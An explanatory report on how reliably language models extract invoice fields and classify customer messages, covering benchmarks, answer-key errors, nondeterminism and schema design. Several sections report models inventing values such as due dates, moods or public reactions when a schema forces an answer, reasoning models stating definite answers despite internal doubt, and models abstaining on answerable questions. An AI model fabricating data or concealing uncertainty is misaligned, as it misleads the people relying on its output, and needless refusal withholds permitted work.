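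The benchmark includes 17 invoices, receipts and similar documents, which are closest to the shop's task. On these, Claude Code scored 99.2% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 97.1%. If each score were the chance of getting any one of an invoice's twelve fields right, and errors were independent, the shop would have about 920 faulty invoices a day with Claude Code and 2,980 with Gemini. Seventeen documents are too few to establish the exact rate, but the assumed 99.5% looks somewhat optimistic for a model working without further checks.

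Newer systems still make mistakes on difficult documents. *ExtractBench Pro* (2026), released in November, focuses on documents that even the strongest models handle poorly. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra extracted 59 documents perfectly, and the most expensive version of LlamaExtract extracted 56. That version of LlamaExtract cost 36.6 cents a page, and Codex cost more than 2.5 times as much. Processing 10,000 one-page invoices a day would cost the shop about $3,700 daily with LlamaExtract and over $9,100 with Codex. The benchmark's documents are unusually hard, so the results don't show how often these systems would make mistakes on ordinary invoices.

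### Mistakes in the reference answers

A benchmark can't measure an error rate much lower than that of its reference answers. Goh and Mueller began their work after noticing that many apparent model errors were mistakes in the answer key. They ran public datasets through Cleanlab's error detector and found wrong or inconsistent answers in every one they examined. In a dataset of financial news, for instance, the key listed certain entities for some texts and omitted equivalent entities for others. Cleanlab has an interest in this finding, and the article gives examples instead of an error rate for each dataset. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) makes the same claim in nearly the same words, so it is probably not independent evidence.

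Barzelay and colleagues at IBM struggled to remove such mistakes from their own answer key. A program wrote every value into the forms, so the values were certain, but a language model had decided which field each value belonged to, and it sometimes confused fields such as city and state. The team screened the answers with software, checked them with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and reviewed the doubtful documents by hand, but still estimates that about 1.5% of the answers are wrong. On 91 of the forms, no model got a perfect score. When the team examined a sample of these forms, most of the top models' apparent errors were faults in the key.

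A model that made no mistakes would score about 98.5% on a benchmark like that. So a test with this answer key can't show that a system gets 99.5% of fields right, let alone the 99.992% the shop would need to get 999 of every 1,000 invoices completely right.

For many of their real documents, Zhang and colleagues ran several extraction systems, accepted a value when all of them agreed, and had people review the disputed values. This saves a lot of work, but if every system makes the same mistake, the mistake becomes the reference answer. They used systems from different model families to make that less likely.

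### How the values go wrong

An accuracy score combines errors with different causes. Apart from values invented for blank fields, most errors in these benchmarks fall into four groups.

**Dropped rows.** On documents of more than 50 pages, 83.7% of the values that Gemini 3.5 Flash returned were correct, but it returned only 26.5% of the values it should have. It mostly returned valid lists that stopped too early, although the prompt told it to list every visible row and not to collapse any. Outright failures count as zero in both averages, so at most three of the 20 documents can have failed, which is too few to explain the missing values. On tables with more than a thousand rows, Gemini scored 1.5%.

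Coding agents avoid some of this by writing a program to read the table, as their prompt recommended. Claude Code scored 87.8% on the same huge tables. A simpler pipeline could send the model a few pages at a time and join the results, though it would need a rule for rows that continue across a page break. Very small models can also become less accurate partway through a single form. In the IBM tests, an 800-million-parameter model was about twice as accurate on the first quarter of the fields as on the last.

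A long document often contains several versions of the same figure, and a model can extract one the schema doesn't call for. A company's earnings presentation may give profit under standard accounting rules on one page and an adjusted profit on another, and a contract may come with a later amendment that changes the price. On documents like these, LlamaExtract scored 93.6%, Codex 91.7% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 87.9%. An invoice can cause the same error if it also shows a total before a discount or an unpaid balance from last month. A precise field description helps. When several systems disagreed and more than one answer was defensible, Zhang and colleagues rewrote the description to add other names for the field, hints about its location and warnings about similar values.

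**Models can confuse neighboring fields.** Similar values often appear close together, such as the gas and electricity meter numbers on a utility bill. Zhang and colleagues give an example from a one-page statement of medical insurance claims. GPT-5.4 Nano, a small and cheap model, gave the column heading "RECIPIENT NAME" as a patient's name and a date as a claim number. For the second claim, it reported an allowed amount of $716, which belonged to the claim above, instead of $696.

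Losing the layout of the page makes this kind of error more likely. When Barzelay and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the plain text of each form, it got 93.3% of the fields right. Adding spaces to keep the columns in position raised accuracy to 96.5%, and also adding the page image raised it to 97.8%. Together, these changes removed about two thirds of the errors.

**Altered copying.** Sometimes a model finds the right value but copies it wrongly. On a deliberately degraded scan of a list of addresses, Codex ran words together and garbled email addresses, perhaps because it used an ordinary text-recognition program. Lift, an open model with 9 billion parameters, changed "Philadelphia Pike" to "Philadelphia Pkwy", which is harder to notice because it looks like a normal address. Models can also add a detail that seems to fit. In a task from Singh and colleagues, a model wrote "American country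 music artist" when the text supported only "country music artist".

Image quality affects some models much more than others. When the IBM team reduced the page images to a quarter of normal resolution, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 98.0% to 96.3%, but GPT-4o fell from 94.8% to 65.7%. If a company tests a model on clean PDFs and then receives faxed invoices, its error rate could rise several-fold without any format errors.

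### What a validator could catch

Each kind of error leaves different traces, so a rule that works well for one may be useless for another. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Error | On an invoice | A rule that catches it | A similar error that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped rows | The last 12 of 40 line items are missing | Line items must add up to the net amount | Missing rows in a price list, which has no total |
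| Wrong occurrence | The total includes last month's unpaid balance | Net plus tax must equal the total | The order number comes from an earlier order that the invoice mentions |
| Neighboring fields | The customer's tax number is in the supplier's field | The tax number must match the supplier file | The due date is in both date fields |
| Altered copying | One digit of the bank account is wrong | The account's check digits must be valid | One digit of the invoice number is wrong |

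If a document gives neither a total nor a row count, code can at least check that the extraction includes rows from every page of a table. Without such a check, missing rows are very hard to detect because the rows that were extracted are all correct.

Requiring every value to appear word for word in the document's text, as Hemmer and colleagues did with receipts, would catch the changed street name in a digital PDF. The text of a scan comes from a separate recognition program that makes its own errors, so the rule would also reject some correct values there. It would not catch the $716 in the insurance example, because that number is on the page.

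To catch a misplaced value, the software needs the location on the page where the model found it. Some extraction services return this location with each value. Zhang and colleagues counted a field as located only if the value was correct and the box around it sufficiently overlapped the true position. LlamaExtract, the best system, scored 46.4% on this test and 84.9% when it only had to identify the right page. The coding agents and general models returned no locations by default. Page numbers could help with a long contract, but they can't distinguish the due date from the invoice date on a one-page invoice.

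## Classification accuracy and repeatability

A label is harder for software to check than an invoice field, whose correct value is usually printed on the page. A customer's message can be about billing without containing the word "billing", and a validator that only checks whether a label is on the list of five will accept a wrong label from that list. Nearly every wrong label is therefore a silent error. Because nobody reads the output, the shop depends on how often the model picks the right label and whether it would give the same message the same label tomorrow.

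### How a model picks a label

In most pipelines, the model writes the label one token at a time. A developer who can see the model's probabilities can use label scoring instead. The software computes how likely the model is to write each permitted label in full, rescales these probabilities to add up to 1, and chooses the label with the highest probability.

These methods can disagree when labels have different lengths. Suppose the model gives "billing" a 30% chance as the first token and "technical" 60%. After "technical", it gives "fault" only 45%, because it would often write "issue" instead. With constrained decoding at temperature zero, the model starts with "technical" and must finish with "fault". Label scoring multiplies the two probabilities, so "technical fault" gets 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27 and ranks below "billing" at 0.30. Some software avoids penalizing long labels by taking a per-token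 average, here √0.27 or about 0.52, which puts "technical fault" first. The problem doesn't arise if every label is a single token.

The difference may rarely matter in practice. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) had models label 12,633 social-media texts in five languages as joy, sadness, anger or fear. Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, scored almost exactly the same with either method, though all four labels were single words.

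In September and October 2026, several vendors released decision models, which take a question and a fixed list of options and return a probability for each option. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) describes one that runs on GPT-6 Luna, an inexpensive general model, and answers up to ten times faster than Luna does when it writes text. Piccolo and colleagues measured a speedup of about five times and found no difference in quality. Format errors had almost disappeared. Out of 50,532 requests, the decision service gave 4 unusable answers, and Luna, which had to write one word, gave 9. Nearly all the other errors were valid labels that didn't match the reference answer.

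A model can also write out its reasoning before it gives a label. The label then depends on that reasoning, so two runs that reason differently can give different labels.

### Prompted models and trained classifiers

The older way to sort text by machine is to fine-tune an encoder, a small model that reads text but doesn't write it, on examples that people have already labelled. Researchers usually compare this approach with large language models by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for each label with equal weight. If only 2% of the shop's messages were about technical faults, that label would still make up a fifth of the score, so a macro-F1 of 0.71 doesn't mean that 71% of labels are right.

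The table shows results for GPT-6 Luna on emotions and for the best prompted model in *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (2026), where the task was to work out why one research paper cites another.

| Task | Prompted model | Classifier trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions, average of ten datasets | 0.706 | 0.717 |
| Emotions in German Reddit posts | 0.854 | 0.712 |
| Emotions in English Reddit posts | 0.563 | 0.778 |
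| Reasons for citations | 0.617 | 0.639 (weakest of five runs) |

The average emotion scores were nearly tied despite large differences in both directions. The German dataset had only 1,388 training texts, which probably lowered the encoder's score, while the English one had 24,802. The English dataset also uses "joy" unusually broadly, as a label for many positive feelings. Jev, a decision model from the company TypeSafe AI, labelled 306 of the 2,034 joyful texts as anger, compared with 126 for the trained encoder. Piccolo and colleagues suggest that the encoder learned the dataset's convention from its examples, though they can't prove it. If a model has only a prompt, the prompt must include such conventions, for example that the shop files lost gift cards under "billing" for historical reasons.

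Trained classifiers do much worse on texts from sources they weren't trained on. Encoders fine-tuned on one emotion dataset and tested on the others averaged 0.553, about 15 points below GPT-6 Luna. A shop that trained a classifier on emails and then used it on chat messages might see a similar drop.

Fine-tuning looks best on standard tasks with plenty of labelled text. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared fine-tuned encoders with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on movie reviews, news topics and encyclopedia entries. The encoders did as well or better, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay. But they were trained on 25,000 to 560,000 examples per task, far more than most companies have.

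Without training examples, size makes a large difference among small models. In *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark of classification without task-specific training, a model with 270 million parameters averaged an F1 score of 0.28, one with 1 billion scored 0.36, and Qwen3-8B scored 0.66, while a 12-billion-parameter model scored only 0.67. The best score, about five points higher, came from an 8-billion-parameter model specialized in ranking texts by relevance. Specialization can also help much smaller models. In the emotion tests, a 2-billion-parameter decision model beat Qwen3.5-2B by almost ten points, although both came from the same base model.

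None of these averages predicts the shop's own results. Piccolo and colleagues estimated that on an eleventh emotion dataset, GPT-6 Luna could plausibly do anywhere from 24 points worse to 21 points better than a trained encoder.

### Human coders

People who classify texts also disagree with each other. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated classification tasks from 14 political science studies. Each task was a yes-or-no question about 100 texts, such as whether a passage discusses taxes. The three researchers, 13 language models and 165 paid online workers all followed the same written instructions, but each worker saw only 20 texts.

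Raw agreement is misleading for such questions. If 95% of texts have nothing to do with taxes, two people who always answer "no" will agree every time without reading anything. Nakamura and colleagues therefore used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On one task the three researchers agreed 88% of the time, with an alpha of 0.73. On another they agreed 90% of the time, but alpha was only 0.37, because nearly all the answers were "no".

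| | Humans with one another | Models with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Seven tasks where humans agreed more | 0.61 | 0.47–0.64 |
| Seven tasks where humans agreed less | 0.28 | 0.29–0.44 |

The model figures exclude Mistral 7B, the oldest and weakest model. The others agreed with the humans about as well as the humans agreed with one another, and much better than the online workers did. Models also tended to disagree with humans on the same texts where humans disagreed with one another. In the first group of tasks, models matched a given researcher about 89% of the time when the other two researchers agreed, and 66% when they didn't.

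Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a model that disagrees with a person isn't necessarily wrong. That seems right for contested texts, but the human standard here was low. The researchers had no training on the tasks and didn't discuss difficult cases, and they acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. People and models can also make the same mistake, so agreement doesn't prove accuracy. Even on the clear texts, about one model answer in nine differed from the held-out researcher's. At that rate, the answers would differ on over 1,000 of the shop's messages a day.

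Results in other studies depend heavily on the task. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) cites research in which GPT-4 classified political tweets more accurately than experts, but also a 2026 study in which models performed poorly on ethnographic texts, even for features on which people strongly agreed.

### Order, definitions and wording

The order of the options can change the answer. Piccolo and colleagues ran each model with four versions of the question and rotated the options so that every emotion appeared once in every position. A model with no preference for position would choose the first option 25% of the time. Qwen3.5-2B chose it about 36% of the time, and on one small dataset its scores on the best and worst versions differed by 31 points. GPT-6 Luna chose every position within a percentage point of 25% of the time, and its scores typically varied by about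 one point between versions. Each version changed both the wording and the order, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

If "billing" is the first label in the shop's prompt, a model like Qwen3.5-2B would probably assign it to too many messages. Shuffling the labels for each message would spread those errors across all the labels without removing them.

The small model also scored lower when the instructions and the text were in different languages. All the instructions were in Italian at first. Matching them to the language of the text raised Qwen3.5-2B's score by about six points on German, Spanish and French texts, but didn't change GPT-6 Luna's score.

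Clearer definitions are among the most effective changes. In one of the political science tasks, agreement among the three researchers was only 0.27. It rose to 0.64 after they rewrote the instructions to say what counts, what doesn't and how to treat mixed cases, and several recent models' agreement with the humans reached 0.54 to 0.64. Mistral 7B and another model of similar size got worse, perhaps because they couldn't handle the longer instructions. Nakamura and colleagues found that giving the model a role, such as "you are an expert coder", had little effect by comparison.

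For the shop, a useful definition might read: "Returns: the customer wants to send an item back. If the item has already gone back and only the refund is missing, choose billing." Labelled examples can show the same distinction, though they don't always help. Piccolo and colleagues cite an earlier study in which examples let a prompted model match a trained one on only some of the emotion datasets.

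A change that helps on average will usually break some items that used to be right. You, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-classifier*, recommend running the old and new prompts on the same labelled texts and applying McNemar's test, which looks only at texts where exactly one prompt is right. If the old prompt alone is right on b texts and the new one alone on c, the statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

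Suppose the shop tries a new prompt on 500 messages, with b = 12 and c = 27. The statistic is 225/39, or about 5.8, which is above the usual cutoff of 3.84, so the improvement is probably real. The shop should still read the 12 messages that only the new prompt gets wrong, in case they are all complaints about double charges.

Minor formatting differences can also change a model's answers. Kang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *When Format Changes Meaning*, found this even in models as strong as GPT-4o, and training a model on varied formats didn't fully fix it. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) found that a prompt's effect depended on both the task and the model, so a prompt that works well for one classifier has to be tested again on another.

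Customers also word the same question differently. *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts* (Alhetelah and Ahmad, 2026) tested five models on 200 opinion questions with five paraphrases each, allowing only "yes", "no" or "neither" as an answer. DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most stable, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B were more easily swayed by wording. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was consistent but disagreed with the other models more often. All five models are now old. Opinion questions have no right answer, so the study measures only stability.

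### Prompt, model or schema?

*Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (Murin, June 2026) compares several of these influences on the same discharge summaries, the notes that hospitals write when patients leave. Murin had two OpenAI models fill in a fixed schema, which asked for the main reason for admission, from a list of 47, and for 17 facts marked "yes", "no" or "not documented". Murin wrote three prompts: one in ordinary prose, one that asked for supporting quotations first, and one in the form of a questionnaire. To compare the models, Murin ran GPT-5.4 nano and the full GPT-5.4 on the same 1,500 notes with all three prompts.

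Switching prompts changed the main reason for admission assigned to roughly one note in eight, while switching models changed it for almost half. The larger model used vague catch-all categories for 26% of notes, compared with 44% for the smaller one. Murin had no reference answers, so couldn't say which model was right when they differed.

For the 17 facts, a larger model didn't make the answers less dependent on the prompt. Median agreement between prompts was 0.69 for the small model and 0.68 for the large one, measured by Cohen's kappa, a chance-corrected scale much like alpha. Most of the disagreement came from the schema, which had separate answers for "no" and "not documented". The prompts largely agreed on whether a note reported something, but differed on whether the note had ruled it out or just not mentioned it. Most of the disagreement disappeared when Murin merged the two answers.

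Merging the two values removes a difficult distinction from the task but doesn't make the model better at reading. It is worth doing if later software treats both values the same way, but a hospital that needs to know whether a doctor checked for an allergy has to keep them separate.

### Average accuracy and freedom from error

Average accuracy doesn't show whether there is any range of inputs on which a model never fails. Ordinary benchmarks can't show this well either, because wrong answer keys hide the last few real errors. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) therefore checked questions from fifteen popular benchmarks and removed or corrected those with wrong or ambiguous answers. Any error on the resulting "platinum benchmarks" should be the model's fault. The leading models of early 2025 still got some primary-school word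 problems wrong.

Cleaning a benchmark to make it platinum removes the kind of ambiguous messages that an inbox contains. A perfect score would show that a model makes no careless mistakes on clear questions, which is necessary for the shop but not enough.

*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) defines a stricter measure, the zero-error horizon, as the largest problem size up to which a model gets every problem right. For multiplication, the size is the larger of the two numbers. Software asks the model for every product of size 1, then size 2, and so on, compares each reply with the exact answer, and stops at the first size with a mistake. The model has to reply with only a number and has no calculator.

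GPT-5.2's horizon for multiplication was 126, meaning it got all 15,876 products up to 126 × 126 right. It answered 10,314 for 127 × 82, when the correct answer is 10,414. It failed much sooner on two simpler tasks, which are classification with two labels. Asked whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones, it was right for every string of up to four digits but said 11000 contains an odd number. It also judged an 11-character string of brackets to be balanced, which is impossible for an odd number of brackets.

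The horizon and average accuracy can give quite different impressions of a model. The table shows five sizes of Qwen2.5 on multiplication.

| Parameters | Correct up to 99 × 99 | Zero-error horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75.9% | 20 |
| 3 billion | 79.3% | 15 |
| 14 billion | 97.1% | 26 |
| 32 billion | 98.6% | 33 |
| 72 billion | 98.6% | 42 |

The horizon can fall even as accuracy rises, as it does between the two smallest models, because a single error on a small problem can lower it. The horizon also depends on the prompt's wording. Across five ways of asking for a product, the 14-billion-parameter model's horizon ranged from 26 to 43. Sato therefore recommends testing several prompts and using the lowest result. Even then, the model could make a mistake inside its horizon when the same problem appears in a different context.

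These results describe a model from December 2025, and the GPT-6 models that have since replaced it may get these cases right. In October 2026, *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) ran a similar test on five open models with up to about 3 billion parameters, covering all products of one- and two-digit numbers and a sample of larger ones. The models got between 25% and 61% right. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only about 1% on average. A tax amount that is 1% off looks normal, so a range check would let it through, but a rule that multiplies the net amount by the tax rate would catch it.

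A pipeline doesn't need the model to multiply, because ordinary code does that exactly. Giving the model a calculator is less safe, since the model may not use it. For a constrained task, the useful part of Sato's work is the exhaustive test. The shop can list all 366 dates in a leap year, though not every message a customer might write. With ten date formats, that makes 3,660 tests of whether the model converts dates correctly. A perfect result still wouldn't show that the model can handle an invoice where the date sits next to something confusing.

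### Why the same message can get a different label

Even at temperature zero, rounding can occasionally change a label, because a rounded sum depends on the order in which the computer adds the numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

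Willison (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, describes work by the AI lab Thinking Machines that points to batch size as the cause of changing replies. Servers process several customers' requests in a batch, and the software orders its additions differently for different batch sizes. The shop's message can therefore get slightly different scores at noon, when the server is busy, than at midnight. The usual explanation had been that graphics chips run many calculations at once and finish them in an unpredictable order.

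Rounding errors are tiny, so they change a label only when two labels are almost tied. "You charged me twice for the kettle" should be safe. But for "I sent the kettle back, so where is my money?", the model might give "billing" 41.01% and "returns" 41.00%, and a rounding error could change the label. A longer reply has more close choices between tokens, and once one token differs, everything after it can differ too. A label on its own is therefore more repeatable than a label after a page of reasoning.

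Thinking Machines fixed the problem by rewriting the basic operations so that they add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. Willison reports that with this code, the open model Qwen3-8B ran deterministically on vLLM, a free program for serving models. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) cites a test in which 1,000 identical requests gave 80 different outputs before the fix and one after it, with about 34% overhead. Morph sells a code-editing service, so it has a product to promote.

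Developers who rent a model usually can't install such a fix, and some can't set the temperature to zero. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano run only at a temperature of 1, according to *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026). OpenAI's decision service doesn't accept a temperature setting.

Piccolo and colleagues tested repeatability by sending all their texts to two commercial services a second time. Jev gave the same answer 98.9% of the time and GPT-6 Luna 95.4%. Luna ran at its default temperature, so some of its changes came from random sampling. At Luna's rate, about 460 of the shop's 10,000 daily messages would get a different label on a second run. Yet Luna's average score was nearly the same both times, because about as many labels became right as became wrong. A team that tracked only average accuracy would not notice that hundreds of customers had ended up in a different queue.

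Perfect repeatability wouldn't make the labels right. A fully deterministic server that returned 10,314 for 127 × 82, instead of 10,414, would return it every time. If it files missing refunds under "returns", it will do so for every customer who words the complaint that way, and running the message again will only produce the same wrong label. Repeatability still helps a developer reproduce the error, change the prompt and see whether the change worked.

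### When the model changes

A pipeline's results can also change when the vendor updates the model. Vendors often offer an alias, such as "latest", that points to whichever version is current. Piccolo and colleagues requested Jev as `jev-latest` in their first tests, when the alias pointed to version 1.13.0, and requested 1.13.0 by number in their later tests. If they had kept using the alias, an update could have changed the results without any change in their code. Murin and Sato got the same benefit, perhaps deliberately, by using dated versions of OpenAI's models.

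Using a fixed version only postpones the change, because vendors eventually retire old models and customers have to switch. A company that runs its own fine-tuned encoder can keep the exact model file indefinitely and restore it after a bad update. Valdes Gonzalez considers this a major advantage over rented models.

Before moving its classification pipeline to a new model, Microsoft runs a sample of conversations through the model and checks whether each label is about as common as before. If the shares have shifted, the engineers adjust the prompt, although they note that a shift sometimes means the new model is more accurate. The check takes little work and needs no correct answers. But if a new model moved 500 of the shop's messages from "billing" to "returns" and another 500 the other way, 1,000 labels would change without affecting the shares. Comparing the two models message by message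 would reveal these changes, and McNemar's test on messages with known labels would show whether they were an improvement.

The messages also change. You et al. warn that even an accurate classifier will get worse as its inputs drift from those its developers tested. If the shop starts selling phone contracts, customers will complain about things that none of the five definitions mention.

Finally, server faults can make a model's output worse even when the model itself hasn't changed. In September 2025, Anthropic explained that faults in its systems had made some of Claude's replies worse over the previous weeks. Garbled text would break the shop's format and be easy to notice, but a fault that makes the software pick the second most likely token would produce wrong labels that still fit the format.

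One defence is to send the same 1,000 labelled messages through the pipeline every day, which would cost about two cents at the price Piccolo and colleagues estimate for GPT-6 Luna on short texts. About 46 labels would differ between any two days because of Luna's normal variation, so only a number well above that would suggest a fault. The check could easily miss a problem that affects one request in a hundred or lasts an hour in the afternoon.

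## Missing, ambiguous and hostile inputs

Testing a pipeline on labelled messages assumes that every message has a right label, but some inputs have no right answer that the schema permits. An invoice may give no due date, or give 3 May on the first page and 3 June on the last. A scan can be too dark to read. A message asking whether the shop is hiring fits none of the four named labels, and a complaint about a late kettle and a double charge fits two. Two experienced clerks sometimes choose different labels for the same message.

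More information would solve some of these problems. A new scan would fix the dark page, and the supplier could say which date is correct. But learning more about the message would not settle the clerks' disagreement if they already understand it equally well but draw the line between labels in different places.

### An invoice with no due date

If the schema requires a due date and the invoice doesn't have one, the model can't produce an output that is both true and valid. Any date it writes would be false, and null, "not stated" or a sentence of explanation would be a format error.

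If 200 of the day's 10,000 invoices lack a due date, the model might have a 70% chance of writing null on each and a 30% chance of inventing a date, perhaps 30 days after the invoice date. Without masking, the shop gets about 140 nulls, which are loud failures, and about 60 invented dates, which are silent errors. Constrained decoding blocks null, so Z is 0.3 and the probability of a date rises to 0.3/0.3, or 1. All 200 invoices then get an invented date. The proof that masking can't lower the chance of a right answer doesn't apply here, because the grammar excludes the right answer, null.

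A retry loop has much the same effect. If attempts are independent, about 152 of the 200 invoices will have an invented date within four attempts. Checking that the due date isn't before the invoice date won't catch these dates.

Some invoices don't give a due date but include terms that determine it, such as "payment within 30 days". The field description should specify whether the model may work out the date. It is safer to have the model extract the 30 days and let code do the addition.

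### One question in three formats

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) measured how much the output format affects fabrication. Thirteen models received 40 social-media posts with counts of likes and replies, but not the replies themselves, and had to describe the public reaction. They answered in prose, in JSON that allowed "insufficient evidence" or null in every field, and in JSON with required fields and no such option. Any concrete claim about the reaction counted as a fabrication. The table shows the results for six of the models.

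| Model | Prose | JSON with a way out | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

Haiku scored 0% in the last column because in all 40 trials it refused to fill in the form and explained why in prose. Opus did the same in 39 of 53 trials. A pipeline would register these replies as format errors, so somebody could find out about them.

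Usman concludes that the form causes hallucination. That is convincing for GPT-5.5 but much less so for the other models. Eight of the nine open models already made up a reaction in at least 82% of their prose answers, so the form could not have raised the rate much. Likes are also some evidence of approval, so answering "positive" is a milder invention than making up a due date.

A second test used 20 support tickets for phone calls that had no transcript. GPT-5.5 filled in the required field for the customer's mood every time, for example with "frustrated". It never invented the required customer quotation, and wrote "no quote available" instead. It couldn't add a similar remark in the mood field, which only accepted moods from a fixed list. When the transcript was present, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every field correctly, so the refusals weren't just general caution.

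Prompt instructions did not reliably prevent fabrication. Telling models not to infer a mood cut fabrication from 39% to 4% when they answered in prose. When the output had required fields, the instruction made no difference for four of the six models tested, including GPT-5.5, though each had only ten trials. A developer could therefore see such an instruction work in a chat window and then fail in the pipeline.

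### Null, "other" and "cannot tell"

The simplest remedy is to let the due date be null. This was enough for GPT-5.5 but not for small models. Usman ran five open models with constrained decoding and a grammar that allowed null. In 200 trials, they never returned null in the three fields describing the reaction to a post, and returned it 12 times in a fourth field for how controversial the post was. Developers using a small model should test whether it ever returns null before relying on this remedy.

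Null can also mean more than one thing. Ferguson and colleagues' benchmark at Contextual AI distinguishes a field with a value, a field that is explicitly null, and a field missing from the output. Leaving out a date that is in the reference answer counts as an omission, and giving a date when the reference answer is null counts as a hallucination. Zhang and colleagues at LlamaIndex score a missing field as null, which is reasonable in a benchmark, but in a pipeline a missing field is a sign that the model may have skipped it. OpenAI's structured outputs require every field, so that sign is lost, and null has to cover both "the page has no date" and "the model didn't find the date".

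A reason code separates these cases. The shop could add a field called `due_date_status`, with the values "found", "not on page", "unreadable" and "conflicting". Code could then apply the supplier's usual terms, request a new scan or contact the supplier. The status should come before the date so that it can influence what the model writes in the date field. On the support tickets, Opus 4.8 devised something similar, a JSON object with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. The object broke the schema, but a program could read it.

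The labels should include "other" and "cannot tell" as separate options. "Other" is for a clear message that fits none of the named labels, such as the question about jobs, and "cannot tell" is for a blank or garbled one. If both go into one category, the shop can't distinguish a broken upload form from a new kind of customer request.

Catch-all labels can hide new kinds of messages. If the shop starts selling phone contracts and 200 customers a day write about them, a good classifier will correctly choose "other", and nobody will learn that the shop needs a sixth label. Models can also overuse vague categories, as Murin's models did with hospital notes. The shop should track the share of messages labelled "other" and regularly read a sample of them. It could also ask the model to suggest a label in free text whenever it chooses "other", which would make a cluster of messages about phone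 contracts easy to spot.

A pipeline can also require a quotation from the document for every value and use code to check that the quotation appears there. On the support tickets, this would have caught all 20 of GPT-5.5's invented moods, because the model gave "no quote available" as the quotation and none of the tickets contain those words. Like the word-for-word rule that Hemmer and colleagues used on receipts, the check can't catch a date that is in the document but was put in the wrong field.

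### A rule that fills the gaps

Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SO-Bench*, take the opposite approach. Their benchmark, made at Apple, has about 1,800 images, each with a schema to fill in. The prompt tells models never to hallucinate values, but to put a placeholder in any required field whose value they can't extract. Unless the schema supplies its own default, these are the rules, with their likely effects in the shop:

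| Type of field | Placeholder | What a later program might do |
|---|---|---|
| Text | `#` | Create a supplier called "#" |
| Number | 0, or the lowest permitted value if 0 is too low | Record an invoice for nothing |
| Yes or no | No | Treat an unanswered question as a "no" |
| Date | 1 January 1970 | Mark the invoice as more than 50 years overdue |
| Fixed list | The first option | File an unreadable message under "billing" |

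The rule makes sense for a benchmark, because it gives every field one expected answer that a program can score, but it is dangerous in a pipeline unless every later step recognizes the placeholders. Code can easily search for "#" or a date in 1970, but it can't tell whether the first option on a list is a placeholder or a real answer. Placeholder zeros for net amount, tax and total even satisfy the sum rule.

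The damage can also be hard to trace. If "billing" comes first on the list, a faulty scanner will look like a rise in billing complaints. Feng and colleagues applied the same rules when they generated their reference answers and about 114,000 training examples, so a model trained on this data would learn to follow them too. Returning null with a reason code would be just as easy to score and much safer to pass on.

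### Whether models abstain when they should

Letting a model decline to answer helps only if it declines at the right times. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Some questions had false premises or no known answer, some were matters of opinion, and some lacked a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight in a question about its medicine. Larger models were hardly any better at abstaining. Training for step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, and models sometimes expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models can detect internally that a problem is unsolvable without stating this in their answers. The models in *AbstentionBench* are now old, and they answered in prose.

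*EviBench* (Shan, Zhuo and colleagues, November 2026) is closer to the shop's task. It tested ten models on 3,182 questions about products sold in livestreams. The models received images, video frames and text, and returned JSON with a field for abstaining. The researchers removed some sources and edited others to contradict the rest. In one example, a size chart gives a length of 52 cm and the edited product text gives 55 cm. The correct response was to abstain on 668 questions and answer the other 2,514.

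| Model | Abstained when it should | Abstained when it shouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 20.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.0% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.6% | 21.4% |
| TLive-Omni-9B | 55.7% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 22.6% | 27.2% |

The best commercial models have improved and now miss few of the cases where they should abstain. Qwen3-Omni-30B abstained more often on questions it could have answered than on those it couldn't, so its abstentions aren't a useful sign of whether the evidence was sufficient.

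Needless abstentions add up when most items are fine. If GPT-5.5's rates held for the shop, it would correctly return null for 194 of the 200 invoices without a due date and invent dates for the other six. But it would return null for almost 1,600 invoices that do have a due date. Invoices are much simpler than livestreams, so the real number of needless nulls should be far lower, but the shop needs to measure it.

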